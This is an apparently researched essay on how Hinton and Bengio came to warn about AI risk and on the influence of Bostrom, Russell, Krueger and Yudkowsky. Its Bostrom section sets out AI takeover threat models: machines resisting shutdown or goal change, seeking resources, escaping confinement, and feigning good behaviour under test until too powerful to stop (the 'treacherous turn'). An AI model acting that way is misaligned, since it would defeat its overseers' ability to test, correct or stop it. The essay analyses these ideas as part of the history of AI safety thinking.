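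Hinton concludes that people probably couldn't stop a digital superintelligence if it wanted control, but this doesn't show that it would want control. LeCun doubts that it would, because he thinks machines will have no destructive emotions unless people build them in. Hinton replies with essentially Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals, and adds his own example. A machine with the task of getting someone to the airport may adopt the subgoal of finding a taxi, and it may also seek more control because that would help it do the task. The argument about digital copies makes advanced AI seem nearer, but it gives no reason to fear advanced AI without an argument like Omohundro's and Bostrom's.

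Nick Frosst, Hinton's first employee at Google's AI laboratory in Toronto and later a founder of the AI company Cohere, thought Hinton overestimated the speed of progress. Frosst told Toronto Life in 2023 that language models take in words, do a lot of mathematics and predict the next word, and that they "don't have the potential to go rogue". Hinton said that calling such a model glorified autocomplete was as stupid as saying that people are made of bits of the animals they eat. The body breaks meat down and builds something new from it. That answers the charge that the models only repeat text they have seen, but it doesn't settle how fast they will improve.

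Programmers had been copying software for decades, and few people were better placed than Hinton to know that two copies of a network could share what they learned. He must have had new reasons to start thinking this was important, and they came from the low-power project and a joke.

### The joke

Soon after leaving Google, Hinton told *Wired* (copy at cur.at) that two insights had alarmed him. One came from PaLM, a Google language model. A few months earlier he had made up a joke and asked PaLM to explain it, and it explained clearly why the joke was funny. He had been telling people for years that AI would take a long time to manage this, and he called it "a kind of litmus test." The other insight was that software could become much more capable without getting close to the complexity of a brain. He had expected otherwise, but PaLM was far simpler than a brain and could do reasoning that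 takes people a lifetime to master.

Hinton no longer remembers the joke, so nobody can check how good the explanation was or whether PaLM had seen similar jokes in its training text. One success is weak evidence, but he had chosen the test in advance and expected it to be a long time before machines could pass it. That makes the result more informative than a performance that merely impressed him. Fortune (2024) called the joke the impetus for his warning, but that leaves out the low-power work.

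Hinton told *Wired* in 2023 that he had thought AI might surpass people in 30 to 50 years, but now thought 5 to 20 more likely. This brought his estimate forward by decades, from 2053–2073 to 2028–2043. In 2015 he had forecast no sooner than 2070, which is at the late end of the older range. He may have shortened his estimate before 2023, remembered it as shorter than it had been, or meant different things by AI on the two occasions.

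He also changed his mind quickly. If the Forward-Forward proposal is the last sign of his old view, the change took about four months. In March 2023, while he still worked at Google, CBS News asked him how likely it was that AI would wipe out humanity. "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say," he answered, as quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. Just after the news of his departure broke, he told a reporter for The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023) that he had been unable to sleep for months.

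### Leaving Google

The *New York Times* reported on 1 May 2023 that Hinton had quit his job at Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, and *TIME* gave the same reason. Hinton said that week that he wanted to discuss safety without worrying about Google's business, and that "as long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that" (Fortune, 2023). He told PBS that nobody had silenced him, but that people who work for a company tend to censor themselves. Some readers suspected the newspaper of exaggerating his views, so Sotala (2023) collected his statements in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* to show that the concern was real.

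In later accounts of his resignation, he gave more weight to his age. He told the University of Edinburgh (2024) that he left "because I was old" and used the opportunity to warn people. In Zhao's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (2025), he says that he had always planned to retire at 75 and timed his departure so that he could talk to the *Times* on 1 May. Brown had already reported in May 2023 that Hinton gave his age as part of the reason. If he retired on schedule, his resignation is weaker evidence of how strongly he believed his warning than if he had given up his job to issue it.

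### Colleagues, students and Yudkowsky

Hinton's way of working makes it hard to trace what he took from other people. His doctoral supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, taught him to solve a problem first and look up the literature afterwards. Hinton told the University of Edinburgh that this suits him as long as he has friends who do read. In neuroscience he seldom reads the original papers and instead talks to his colleague Terry Sejnowski, "who's read everything". An idea of Bostrom's could therefore have reached him in conversation without leaving a citation. But Hinton also rediscovers ideas on his own. As a student he proved a theorem about neural networks and wrote it up as what would have been his first paper. When he looked for references to add, he found the proof in a textbook.

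Several people near Hinton took the danger seriously. Roger Grosse, a professor at the University of Toronto who also worked for the AI company Anthropic, urged him to speak up about his concerns, according to Toronto Life. Hinton evidently had those concerns already, so Grosse influenced his decision to speak up more than what he believed. Another Toronto colleague, David Duvenaud, had specialised in AI safety since about 2021. Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student, co-founded OpenAI and in July 2023 announced a team there to work on controlling superintelligence. In the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, Hinton named all three as researchers working on safety. Any of them could have passed on the early advocates' arguments to him before 2023, but no known record shows that they did. Hinton's emails with them from the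 winter of 2022–23 would be the obvious place to look for one.

Hinton had also listened to Yudkowsky. "I listened to him thinking he was going to be crazy," he told *Wired*. He decided that Yudkowsky wasn't crazy at all, though he found talk of bombing data centres unhelpful. He didn't say when he had listened to him. *Wired* had just mentioned a recent TED talk by Yudkowsky, and if that was what Hinton heard, he had probably already changed his mind about AI.

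Two other contacts came too late to have caused the change. Hinton gave his Cambridge lecture, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk organised, later in May 2023, after he had gone public. He signed the statement on extinction at the end of that month. The AI researcher David Krueger, who has been warning of the danger for more than a decade, told Canadian parliamentarians that he had initiated the statement, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

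Hinton's alien comparison is weak evidence that he was influenced by Russell. He told both The Spectator and PBS that it was as if aliens had landed and people hadn't taken it in because the aliens spoke good English. Russell had been talking about aliens since 2013, but his give decades of notice, while Hinton's have already arrived, and the comparison is an obvious one. The argument about subgoals is better evidence of influence. In 2015 Hinton's only support for his claim about control was that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. By May 2023 he could also explain why a machine would seek control as a subgoal, which the early advocates had been explaining for fifteen years. He seems to have come up with his own illustrations, the taxi and a general who orders soldiers to kill the other side without telling them where to point their guns. Subgoals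 were also a standard idea in AI when he was a student. Still, if he got any part of his case from the advocates, it was probably this argument.

### How he has told the story since

Hinton has explained his views many times. Gardels wrote about a lecture Hinton gave at Oxford in 2024, and The Singju Post transcribed a June 2025 podcast. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding* quotes his undated conversation with the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz. The table compares these three accounts with the earlier ones.

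| Date | Account | What changed his mind |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | *Wired*, copied by cur.at | PaLM explained a joke, and a program simpler than a brain could reason |
| May 2023 | Bennett and Cuevas | A model with far fewer connections than a brain knows more than any person |
| Autumn 2023 | Toronto Life | Brain-like, low-power AI worked worse than digital AI |
| 2024 | Gardels | An "epiphany" when GPT-4 came out |
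| June 2025 | The Singju Post | No cause given; he had been slow to see a risk that others saw 20 years ago |
| Undated | CEOInterviews | "A combination of two things", one of them Google's chatbots explaining jokes |

The main elements of Hinton's account stay the same, and he mentioned both the joke and the sharing of knowledge between copies of a model within days of leaving Google. The details vary more. The program that explained his jokes is PaLM in *Wired* and ChatGPT in Toronto Life, while he told Kantrowitz that Google's chatbots had done it before OpenAI's. If that is right, he may have seen a joke explained before November 2022, when he was still proposing brain-like algorithms. In that case, the joke would have shocked him but changed his mind only after his low-power work had failed. GPT-4 is the least likely trigger, because it came out in mid-March 2023 and by the start of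 May he had been losing sleep for months. The word "epiphany" comes from Gardels.

The oldest part of Hinton's argument is the example of a mother and baby. In 2015 he gave it as an exception to the rule that the less intelligent don't control the more intelligent. Ten years later he told Zhao that engineers should give superintelligent machines something like a maternal instinct, and he called the baby the only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He described the proposal as a few months old, though the observation behind it was at least ten years old. He has also kept using the rule. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, an essay about the Kantrowitz podcast, opens with his challenge to name one case of a dumber thing controlling a smarter one.

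His forecasts no longer seem to depend on tests like the joke. An impressive model had shortened his estimate in 2023. In 2025 he told Zhao that GPT-5 had disappointed him, but that superintelligence would still arrive even sooner than he had expected because so much money and talent was going into AI.

Hinton has given the early advocates little credit, and apart from his remark about Yudkowsky, he doesn't name them in these accounts. In the 2025 podcast he acknowledged that some people had seen the risk 20 years earlier, which would be about 2005, when Bostrom founded his institute, but he doesn't say that they persuaded him. He also said he had recognised only a few years before the podcast that the risk was real and "might be coming quite soon". The record fits a recent change of mind about how soon the risk might arrive better than one about whether it was real, since he already doubted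 in 2015 that people could control a more intelligent machine.

### What changed, and who changed it

Hinton accepted the control claim by 2015, but its source is unknown. He could have got it from Bostrom or Turing, or from thinking about animals and children. His version is so simple that he would probably have believed it even if the early advocates had never existed. He may have got the argument about subgoals from them later, directly or through a colleague.

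Hinton gave the danger priority once he thought it was close. In 2015 the pleasure of discovery had mattered more to him. By 2023 he was giving up research anyway, so he had less to lose by changing his priorities than a younger scientist would have had. Grosse encouraged him to speak out, and retirement made it easier. But he was hardly just doing what the people around him wanted. Aaron Brindle, who had long handled his press at Google, warned him that speaking out might overshadow everything else he had achieved.

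Of Hinton's beliefs, the one about timing is the one his own technical work most clearly changed, and none of the other four has as strong a case. The 2015 forecast and the November 2022 proposal both predate the change, and his first public warning came only a few months after the proposal. He also gives an unusual explanation for the change, a failed attempt to save electricity. If he were only guessing at the cause, as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects did, he would more likely have named ChatGPT or a famous book. Suppose there was a 40% chance that he would tell this story if his own work had changed his mind, and a 4% chance if other people had changed it and he had forgotten. The story would then multiply the odds of the first explanation over the second by ten, which is 10 decibels of evidence, a third of what Fairfield and Charman would call decisive.

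Hinton did not change his mind entirely independently, because the cause was partly chatbots that other people had built, which also alarmed Bengio in the same months. Hinton's notebooks from that winter might show whether he had given up on brain-like computers before or after he saw a machine explain a joke.

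## Yoshua Bengio: a student, a book and ChatGPT

Unlike Hinton, Bengio names the people who influenced him. In his essay of August 2023 and an interview with Lovely that autumn, he credited a student, a book by Russell, two OpenAI models and a lecture by Hinton. Bengio's account is fairly easy to check, because the student has published his own version and Bengio had explained in earlier interviews why he wasn't worried.

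### Krueger in Montreal

David Krueger was already worried about human extinction when he came to the University of Montreal in 2013. Bengio supervised his master's degree, and Krueger stayed for a doctorate with Bengio's colleague Aaron Courville. In *Diary of a Doomer*, an essay for his newsletter The Real AI, Krueger recounts that as an undergraduate he met an admirer of Kurzweil who convinced him that AI would be the most important event in human history, though he thought it was probably at least a century away. He also thought that people warning of an AI takeover in "obscure corners of the internet" had pretty good arguments. In late 2012 he watched Hinton's online lectures on neural networks, cut his estimate to a couple of decades and decided to join a deep-learning laboratory. Krueger thus came to expect AI sooner, and to worry about controlling it, ten years before Bengio did.

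Krueger expected to find that the experts either had good reasons for calm, looked forward to machines replacing people, or hadn't thought about it. Most of them hadn't thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he was crazy.

Bengio told Lovely that he first came across the idea about a decade earlier, around 2013, and that he "didn't really pay too much attention". Krueger's memories suggest a slightly later date, because he kept quiet at first and the arguments with Bengio that he describes took place after the press had taken up *Superintelligence*. According to Krueger, Bengio said people were worried because they "read too much science fiction". Bengio also played down the danger on Radio-Canada and sent the broadcast to the laboratory's mailing list, with an article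 criticising the first big open letter from Tegmark's institute, which came out in January 2015. Krueger answered that he agreed more with the alarmists, and 66 replies followed, 21 from him and 11 from Bengio. In person, Bengio objected that whales have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent.

In his first email to the list, which he has since published, Krueger quoted a passage from the research agenda that went with the letter, on why a system with a task to complete would avoid being switched off. He added that nobody had yet designed a workable shut-down button for such a system, and pointed to a paper from Yudkowsky's institute that described the problem as wide open. So the early advocates' argument had reached Bengio in writing about four years before he read Russell's book. He rejected it, but his eleven replies suggest he was paying some attention. That fits better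 with his statement in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade than with what he told Lovely.

Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that for most of his time in the field, extinction was a taboo subject and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it (openparliament.ca). A scientist who seemed calm in public might therefore have been worried in private. Bengio doesn't seem to have been, since he was as dismissive in his own laboratory as he was on the radio.

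### What he said between 2016 and 2019

In January 2016 a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked Bengio whether AI might start to improve itself and become hard to control (Knight, 2016, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*). "It's not how AI is built these days," he replied. He said machines did improve themselves, but very slowly, from millions of examples, and only in specialised ways. He was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and job losses, but he agreed that people should be discussing the long-term consequences.

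He also told Knight what AI still lacked. Machines needed people to label their training data, and they could not combine learning with reasoning. They were also "still far from" understanding language, by which he meant reading a paragraph and then answering any question about it reasonably, as a person would.

Less than seven years later, ChatGPT could more or less do this, and it had learned mostly by predicting the next word in unlabelled text. Two of the three obstacles had largely gone, and Bengio thought GPT-4 had made visible progress on the third. This is the best evidence that the machines themselves changed his mind about timing, because he had described the test in print long before any machine could pass it. Hinton had a similar test, whether a machine could explain a joke, but the only evidence for it is his own later account.

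A 2016 post on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, quoted extracts from the interview and concluded that Bengio had joined the public sceptics (V_V, 2016, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*). Krueger commented later that year that he had discussed the issue with Bengio several times and "he has moved on this issue". He said the same of LeCun and of Andrew Ng, another leading deep-learning researcher. LeCun never became alarmed, so a softer attitude in 2016 was not enough to lead to a warning in 2023.

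Bengio then attended a conference that Tegmark's institute held at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. In an interview with the institute afterwards (Conn, 2017, *Yoshua Bengio Interview*), he said that discussions of safe AI had left a strong impression on him, and he called a talk by Russell "pretty inspiring". He agreed that he had not been thinking about safety as much before the conference, and said he had not really known the people who worked on it. Russell therefore influenced him two years before the book, although Bengio doesn't mention the talk in his 2023 essay.

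He also signed the principles that came out of the conference. One of them called for highly autonomous systems whose goals "can be assured" to match human values. Bengio told Conn that "assured" was too strong, because people have many innate values that a machine could not learn from data and that philosophers might struggle to spell out. He later told Lovely that if someone had asked him even five years earlier whether machines cleverer than people would be dangerous, he might have answered that we would simply build them to do what we want. But in 2017 he already knew it wasn't that simple, so he may remember learning more from Russell's book than he did.

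In July 2017 Open Philanthropy gave Bengio's institute $2.4 million over four years for research on AI safety, of which $1.6 million was for Bengio and his colleagues at the University of Montreal. According to the foundation's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017), he had proposed several lines of research, and it found "significant overlap" between his perspective on safety and its own. Funders may overestimate how far the people they fund agree with them, but Bengio had at least thought about the problem enough to suggest how to study it. A later Open Philanthropy grant supported joint research by the university and Bostrom's institute, which is evidence of a link between the institutions but not between Bengio and Bostrom.

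People who followed the subject saw the 2017 grant as a sign that Bengio had changed his mind. In *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, an online discussion of the news, one person remembered him as "pretty dismissive" three years earlier and credited the Asilomar conference with the change. Another said that Krueger ran safety meetings at the institute and had "played a significant role" in getting Bengio more interested. The comments are brief and second-hand, but they were written before Bengio's famous conversion in 2023, so they could not have been attempts to claim credit for it.

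Before 2019, Bengio had disputed the danger, softened his view, attended a conference and accepted money to study the danger. His essay leaves most of this out, so a reader would think he had hardly considered the subject by then. None of this changed his main research or what he talked about most in public. In a November 2018 interview, excerpted in Slashdot's *Yoshua Bengio, a Grand Master of Modern AI*, he objected to the idea of a race between countries and said he would rather think about how to make sure AI served as many people as possible.

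His reported remarks are less reliable evidence than these interviews. In April 2026 Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reminded him that he had apparently told the New York Times in 2019 that fears of losing control were "ridiculous". Bengio thought he had been talking about the *Terminator* films, with their time travel. He has also disowned the BBC's May 2023 headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. But he didn't claim to have been worried in 2019. He told Wiblin he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was far in the future.

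### The book and the winter of ChatGPT

Bengio read and evaluated a preprint of *Human Compatible*. He says he understood Russell's argument about badly chosen objectives intellectually but had not fully digested what it meant for him emotionally, and he went on feeling good about his work. He explains that he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and that the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He also expected society to benefit greatly from AI long before it became dangerous. Finally, he thought an AI so far in the future would probably work quite differently from existing ones, so safety measures for it would be hard to design.

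All of these reasons depend on the danger being distant, so none of them would hold if he came to believe that human-level AI was near.

Time's profile *Yoshua Bengio*, for which he gave an interview in the same month as the essay, describes his reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral". According to the essay, he first looked for its failures and found some, and took a month or two to become impressed. The essay's account is probably more accurate, because it is more detailed and less dramatic, and begins with him trying to prove that ChatGPT wasn't very good.

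Bengio had thought AI lacked system 2, the psychologists' name for slow, deliberate reasoning as opposed to quick intuition. ChatGPT's incoherent answers seemed to confirm that it was still far from this. GPT-4, released in March 2023, reasoned better, but Bengio thought its design was probably not fundamentally different. He thought OpenAI had probably just used more computing power and trained it for longer or on better data. He had also spent more than two years working on a new way of training large networks that might give them system 2 reasoning.

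This meant that either existing methods would learn to reason if companies made the models bigger, or they lacked an ingredient that he might be close to finding. He couldn't count on having decades in either case. Researchers are poor judges of how close their own projects are to success, but that bias alone doesn't explain why his estimate changed, because he would have had it in 2019 too, when he expected a long wait.

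Bengio's new estimate, with 90% confidence, was that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. Counted from 2023, that means between 2028 and 2043, with a 10% chance that it arrives sooner, later or never. The essay gives his old estimate as "decades to centuries", but when Lovely described it as 20 to 100 years, Bengio said "exactly". Hinton had given *Wired* the same range of 5 to 20 years in May 2023, three months before the essay. Two people could easily choose such round numbers separately, but one could also have picked them up from the other, so the match can't be treated as independent confirmation.

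### One plus one

Bengio told Lovely that once his timeline had changed, it was like "one plus one equals two". He had learned from Russell that nobody knew how to make advanced AI safe, and now he thought such AI might arrive in as little as five years.

The two beliefs combine more like factors in a multiplication. The chance that people lose control of AI within 20 years is the chance that it arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that they fail to control it if it does. The table's numbers are invented, though the 90% roughly matches Bengio's new estimate.

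| | 5% chance that it arrives within 20 years | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| **5% chance that people fail to control it** | 0.25% | 4.5% |
| **40% chance** | 2% | 36% |

The table suggests how Russell's book could have influenced Bengio along with ChatGPT, even though the book changed nothing for almost four years. When Bengio expected a long wait, accepting Russell's argument would have raised the risk only from 0.25% to 2%, which a busy scientist could still put aside. With the shorter wait, accepting it raises the risk from 4.5% to 36%.

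That reply shows that the control claim mattered to Bengio, but he may not have needed the book to get it. He had already come across it in Krueger's emails and in Russell's talk at Asilomar. After ChatGPT he read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. If Russell had never written the book, Bengio could have learned the same thing from that reading within months. But he would have been less likely to do the reading, or to take it seriously, if he had never heard of the subject from Krueger or Russell. So the book by itself probably made a modest difference, and Krueger, Russell and the writers they drew on together probably made a larger one.

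Bengio might well have signed the letter of March 2023 even if he had never accepted Russell's argument. In his essay, he describes his further reading only after his decision to sign, and his stated reasons for signing are largely about misuse. He argues that language models had absorbed a great deal about people and society, and that someone with little skill or money could turn a harmless model into a malicious one by prompting it or training it a little further. Programs such as AutoGPT had shown how easily anyone could make a chatbot pursue goals on the internet. He also mentions loss of control, but alongside carelessness and malice. He had been more worried about misuse than about machines taking over since at least 2016.

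He also told Lovely that one can reach the same fear without "complicated arguments" about machines misunderstanding their goals. Some people want machines to surpass humanity and look after their own interests, and if those people succeed, the machines will be dangerous because somebody designed them to be independent. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly called it speciesist to object to superintelligence, and Bengio said that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had argued along the same lines. Bengio said this view gave him "the creeps" and that working towards such machines should be a crime.

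### Love and self-deception

In recent interviews Bengio has talked more about why he didn't worry sooner. He told Goldman, in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (2026), that people don't let themselves think thoughts that threaten their view of who they are. He had done this himself until the danger "exploded in my face thinking about my children". Three months later he told Wiblin that he had looked away because "you want to feel good about your work". He said that reason alone was too weak to overcome this, and that it took another emotion, love of his children.

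Otherwise, he told Wiblin much the same story about Krueger, Russell's book and ChatGPT as he had told in 2023. The 2023 essay also included the emotional part. He wrote that researchers need to see themselves as good, and that he thought constantly of his 20-month-old grandchild. But there it came after the technical reasons, while in 2026 it was his main answer when he asked himself why he had changed his mind.

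Love of his children can't by itself explain why he changed his mind in 2023, because he presumably loved them just as much in 2019. The grandchild, born around the end of 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT, was a newer influence. Nisbett and Wilson would expect a person's explanations to become more conventional with time, and love of one's family is a reason anyone would accept. Still, Bengio is answering two different questions. ChatGPT explains why he changed his estimate that winter. Emotion may explain why he then acted on it when colleagues who saw the same chatbot did not, though he admits he doesn't know why emotion works for some people and not others.

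Wiblin was wary of this kind of explanation. Critics of AI safety say that people like him have read too much science fiction or want to believe their work is important, and he finds that neither credible nor persuasive. Bengio's explanation has the same weakness. If the wish to feel good about his work kept him calm in 2019, the same wish could keep him worried now that he does safety research. Bengio agreed that people have to answer the arguments one by one. He told Wiblin that for a while he had hoped to be reassured and sought out people who thought everything would be fine, but they failed to convince him.

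His fear has also changed as his research has progressed, which is some evidence that arguments affect it. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI. Companies train chatbots to imitate and please people, whereas he wants to train a system with no goals of its own to estimate how likely statements are to be true. In October 2025 he told the Wall Street Journal that his concern about existential risk had not diminished, according to Slashdot's *A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction*. In January 2026 he told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. By April he thought a small group using AI to set up a worldwide dictatorship was probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, because he could now see a way to prevent such a loss.

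These statements are compatible if he thinks a solution exists but companies may not adopt it. If the control claim is what frightened him, finding a possible solution should have made him less afraid of losing control, and it did. But he is not a neutral judge of his own solution. According to Wiblin, critics argue that it would be less solid in practice and might come too late.

### What passed between the five

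The clearest links between members of the group involve Bengio. The table lists them in order, and Krueger was the go-between in the first two.

| From | To | When | What he passed on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Krueger | Late 2012 | The belief that deep learning might lead to advanced AI within decades | Krueger's essay and testimony |
| Krueger | Bengio | From about 2014 | The control claim | Krueger's emails and his 2016 comment; Bengio's interviews |
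| Russell | Bengio | 2017 and 2019 | The control claim and ideas for a solution | Bengio's interview in January 2017 and his 2023 essay |
| Tegmark | Bengio | 2017 and 2023 | A conference to attend and a letter to sign, both from his institute | The same interview and essay |
| Hinton | Bengio | May 2023 | The reason human-level AI would soon become superhuman | Bengio's 2023 essay |

Hinton influenced Bengio in two ways. Krueger went to Montreal because of Hinton's lectures, and argued with Bengio there about extinction. Hinton can't have intended this, since at the time he expected no human-level AI before 2070. Later, Hinton gave a talk in Cambridge on how fast digital machines share knowledge. Bengio says human speech, by comparison, carries only 39 bits a second. Bengio had signed the open letter about two months before the talk, so it strengthened a view he already held.

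That is how Bengio could tell Time that he and Hinton had not talked to each other and still credit Hinton in the same month. They probably reached the conclusion separately, but by August 2023 Bengio was using one of Hinton's arguments to support it. Russell and Krueger both connect Bengio with the early advocates. Russell's version of the control claim relied partly on Yudkowsky and Omohundro, and Krueger had read the early advocates' arguments online before he came to Montreal.

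So Bengio's warning adds less evidence than a fully independent one would. We assumed earlier that each independent expert's warning doubles the odds that the danger is real. If Russell and Hinton are independent of each other, their warnings together multiply the odds by 4. Adding Bengio's would raise that to 8 if he had reached his view alone, and leave it at 4 if he had merely repeated theirs. Counting his warning as half an independent one gives a total of about 5.7.

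Bengio's opinion on the control claim may deserve more than half weight, even though he got the claim from other people. He argued against it in 2015, had a stake in its being false, and looked for a rebuttal before he accepted it, so he checked the argument more thoroughly than a sympathetic expert who agreed at once would have. On timing, Bengio drew on research on reasoning and Hinton on research on low-power hardware, but both were also reacting to the same few chatbots, which could have misled them in the same way.

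Their names then helped to recruit others. According to *Doom Inc* (Brownell, 2023), Tegmark emailed Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, in late May 2023 with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Hinton, Bengio and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, all signed the statement on extinction, which appeared at the end of that month with hundreds of signatures. Some people may have signed such appeals because of their own judgement of the danger, and others because Hinton and Bengio had signed.

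## What Superintelligence and the meetings around it changed

Bengio doesn't name Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among the influences that changed his mind, and the other four aren't known to have credited it either. Still, the book soon had a reputation for converting scientists. In November 2015 a writer at Doof Media (2015), a small website, counted Hawking and Russell among the people it had influenced. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark had all warned about AI before the book went on sale in July 2014, so the published book can't have caused those warnings. But Bostrom had been sharing his ideas in talks, papers and discussions for years, and they could have reached the three men earlier.

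### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a machine might be brilliant at science and care only about paper clips. He means that such a machine is possible, not that engineers are likely to build one. A philosopher may object that every rational being must recognise moral truths, so a very intelligent machine would too. Bostrom can accept this if a machine could know what is right without wanting to do it.

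Machines with quite different final goals would still have similar intermediate ones. Bostrom discusses five: staying in existence, keeping their present goals, becoming more intelligent, perfecting their technology and acquiring resources. A machine built to make paper clips would resist a change of goal, for example, because it could predict that it would then make fewer paper clips. Bostrom argues that even a machine asked for exactly a million paper clips might go on using up resources to check its count, because it could never be completely certain the count was correct.

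He then asks how fast a machine could go from human level to far beyond it. The answer depends on how much skilled effort goes into improving the machine, which he calls optimization power, and on how hard it is to improve, which he calls recalcitrance:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

While people do the work, the effort may stay roughly constant. Once the machine does most of it, the effort grows as the machine becomes more intelligent. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The machine starts at human level, counted as 1, and at first improves by 0.1 a year.

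| Who does the work, and how hard it is | Time to reach 2 | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People; difficulty stays the same | 10 years | 90 years | 990 years |
| The machine; difficulty stays the same | 7 years | 23 years | 46 years |
| The machine; difficulty falls in proportion to its intelligence | 5 years | 9 years | 9.9 years |
| The machine; difficulty rises with the square of its intelligence | 15 years | 495 years | About 50,000 years |

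So a machine that improves itself need not cause an explosion. In the last row, the machine does all the work of improving itself, and progress still becomes very slow. Nobody has measured recalcitrance for machines near human level. Bostrom expects it to be low because the brains of a village idiot and a genius are almost identical. He told Khatchadourian that researchers might take decades to build a machine as clever as the idiot, notice nothing alarming, and be very close to building one far cleverer than the genius.

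Finally, Bostrom argues that such a machine would be hard to control. People could try to limit what it can do, by cutting it off from the world or installing tripwires that shut it down, or they could try to choose what it wants. But a superintelligence might talk its way out of confinement, and a goal that sounds harmless might have a horrible solution, such as paralysing people's faces into permanent grins to make them smile. Tests might not reveal bad goals, because a machine that had them would have reason to behave well until it was too powerful to stop. Bostrom calls the change in behaviour that would follow the treacherous turn. A sceptic can fairly complain that good behaviour is then worthless as evidence of safety in any machine that can plan such a deception, though weaker machines should still show their faults.

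The argument in *Superintelligence* depends heavily on how fast AI improves. If improvement is slow, people can correct their mistakes, and the argument becomes a warning about a difficult engineering problem. Russell's version in *Human Compatible* is closer to that warning, since a competent machine with a badly chosen goal is dangerous however long it took to build.

Bostrom writes in the preface that his argument does not assume a big breakthrough is near, and he calls it only "somewhat likely" that superintelligence will arrive this century. A reader could therefore accept the whole book and still think, as Bengio did in 2019, that there was plenty of time.

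### Old ideas from an Oxford professor

Little of this was new to anyone who had followed Bostrom. In his first paper on the subject in the 1990s, he predicted that people would create superior artificial intellects if someone could guarantee their safety, and probably even if nobody could. According to *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a biographical chapter, he was writing about machine intelligence as an existential risk by 2001. He published the paper-clip example in 2003, and in 2012 he set out his claims about final and intermediate goals in an article with the same title as the book's chapter on them. The book also discusses at length Yudkowsky's proposal that a machine should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

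Bostrom's main addition was to organise these ideas, with a model of the takeoff and a systematic list of safeguards. This is what Khatchadourian meant by bringing rigour to existing ideas. Scientists who learned the argument from Bostrom were therefore partly learning it from Yudkowsky, which makes the book's influence hard to separate from Yudkowsky's.

Bostrom's standing may have mattered more than anything he added. He told Khatchadourian that "cranks" had traditionally occupied the subject, and that academics kept away for fear of being mistaken for them. The writer at Doof Media thought critics had been able to dismiss Yudkowsky as a high-school dropout who wrote Harry Potter fan fiction, whatever the merit of his arguments. They couldn't so easily dismiss an Oxford professor published by Oxford University Press.

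Philosophers received *Superintelligence* better than AI researchers did. Peter Singer and Derek Parfit regarded it as an important work, and Bill Gates also recommended it. But Khatchadourian found that many prominent AI researchers thought Bostrom's basic views implausible or a distraction. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex".

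### Who knew the book before it came out

In his acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks 60 people for extensive discussions that helped clarify his thinking, including Russell, Tegmark, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. He does not list Hawking, Hinton or Bengio among them. He also thanks 11 people for especially detailed comments. One was Nicholas Hay, Russell's doctoral student and a contributor to the 2009 textbook, so someone who worked closely with Russell probably saw at least part of the manuscript.

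The dates don't show whether Superintelligence reached Russell before he spoke in Dulwich. According to an encyclopedia entry on the book, its acquisition by Oxford University Press became public in November 2013, the month of his talk. Its Library of Congress number also dates from 2013. A substantial draft probably existed by then, but Russell could have read it in the autumn of 2013, the following spring or only in proof. Bostrom's thanks are also for conversations that helped him, so Russell may have influenced the book as well as being influenced by it.

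The endorsements suggest that phrases passed in both directions. In the endorsement printed by the Future of Humanity Institute, Tegmark asks how people can ensure that superhuman AI, if it becomes the biggest event in human history, does not become the last. That line comes from the joint article, and Russell says he had used it in Dulwich. Russell's endorsement is worded like Bostrom's preface, which calls controlling superintelligence "quite possibly the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced", so he may have got the phrase from Bostrom.

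Musk, the book's most famous supporter, recommended it on Twitter in August 2014, before the American publication date of 3 September given by Amazon, though he may have bought a British copy. He had already talked to Bostrom at length, so the book can't have introduced him to the subject.

### The sceptics at Asilomar

AI researchers had formally discussed the danger five years before the book. In 2007 their main professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), elected Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as its president. Horvitz had been friendly with Good. He was surprised that people outside the field studied Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine like a Bible, and he thought AI researchers should examine the possibility even if they considered it crazy.

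Horvitz and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, set up a panel. After months of emails and phone calls, it met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had discussed the hazards of genetic engineering in 1975. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants. None of the five scientists was among them, nor were Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

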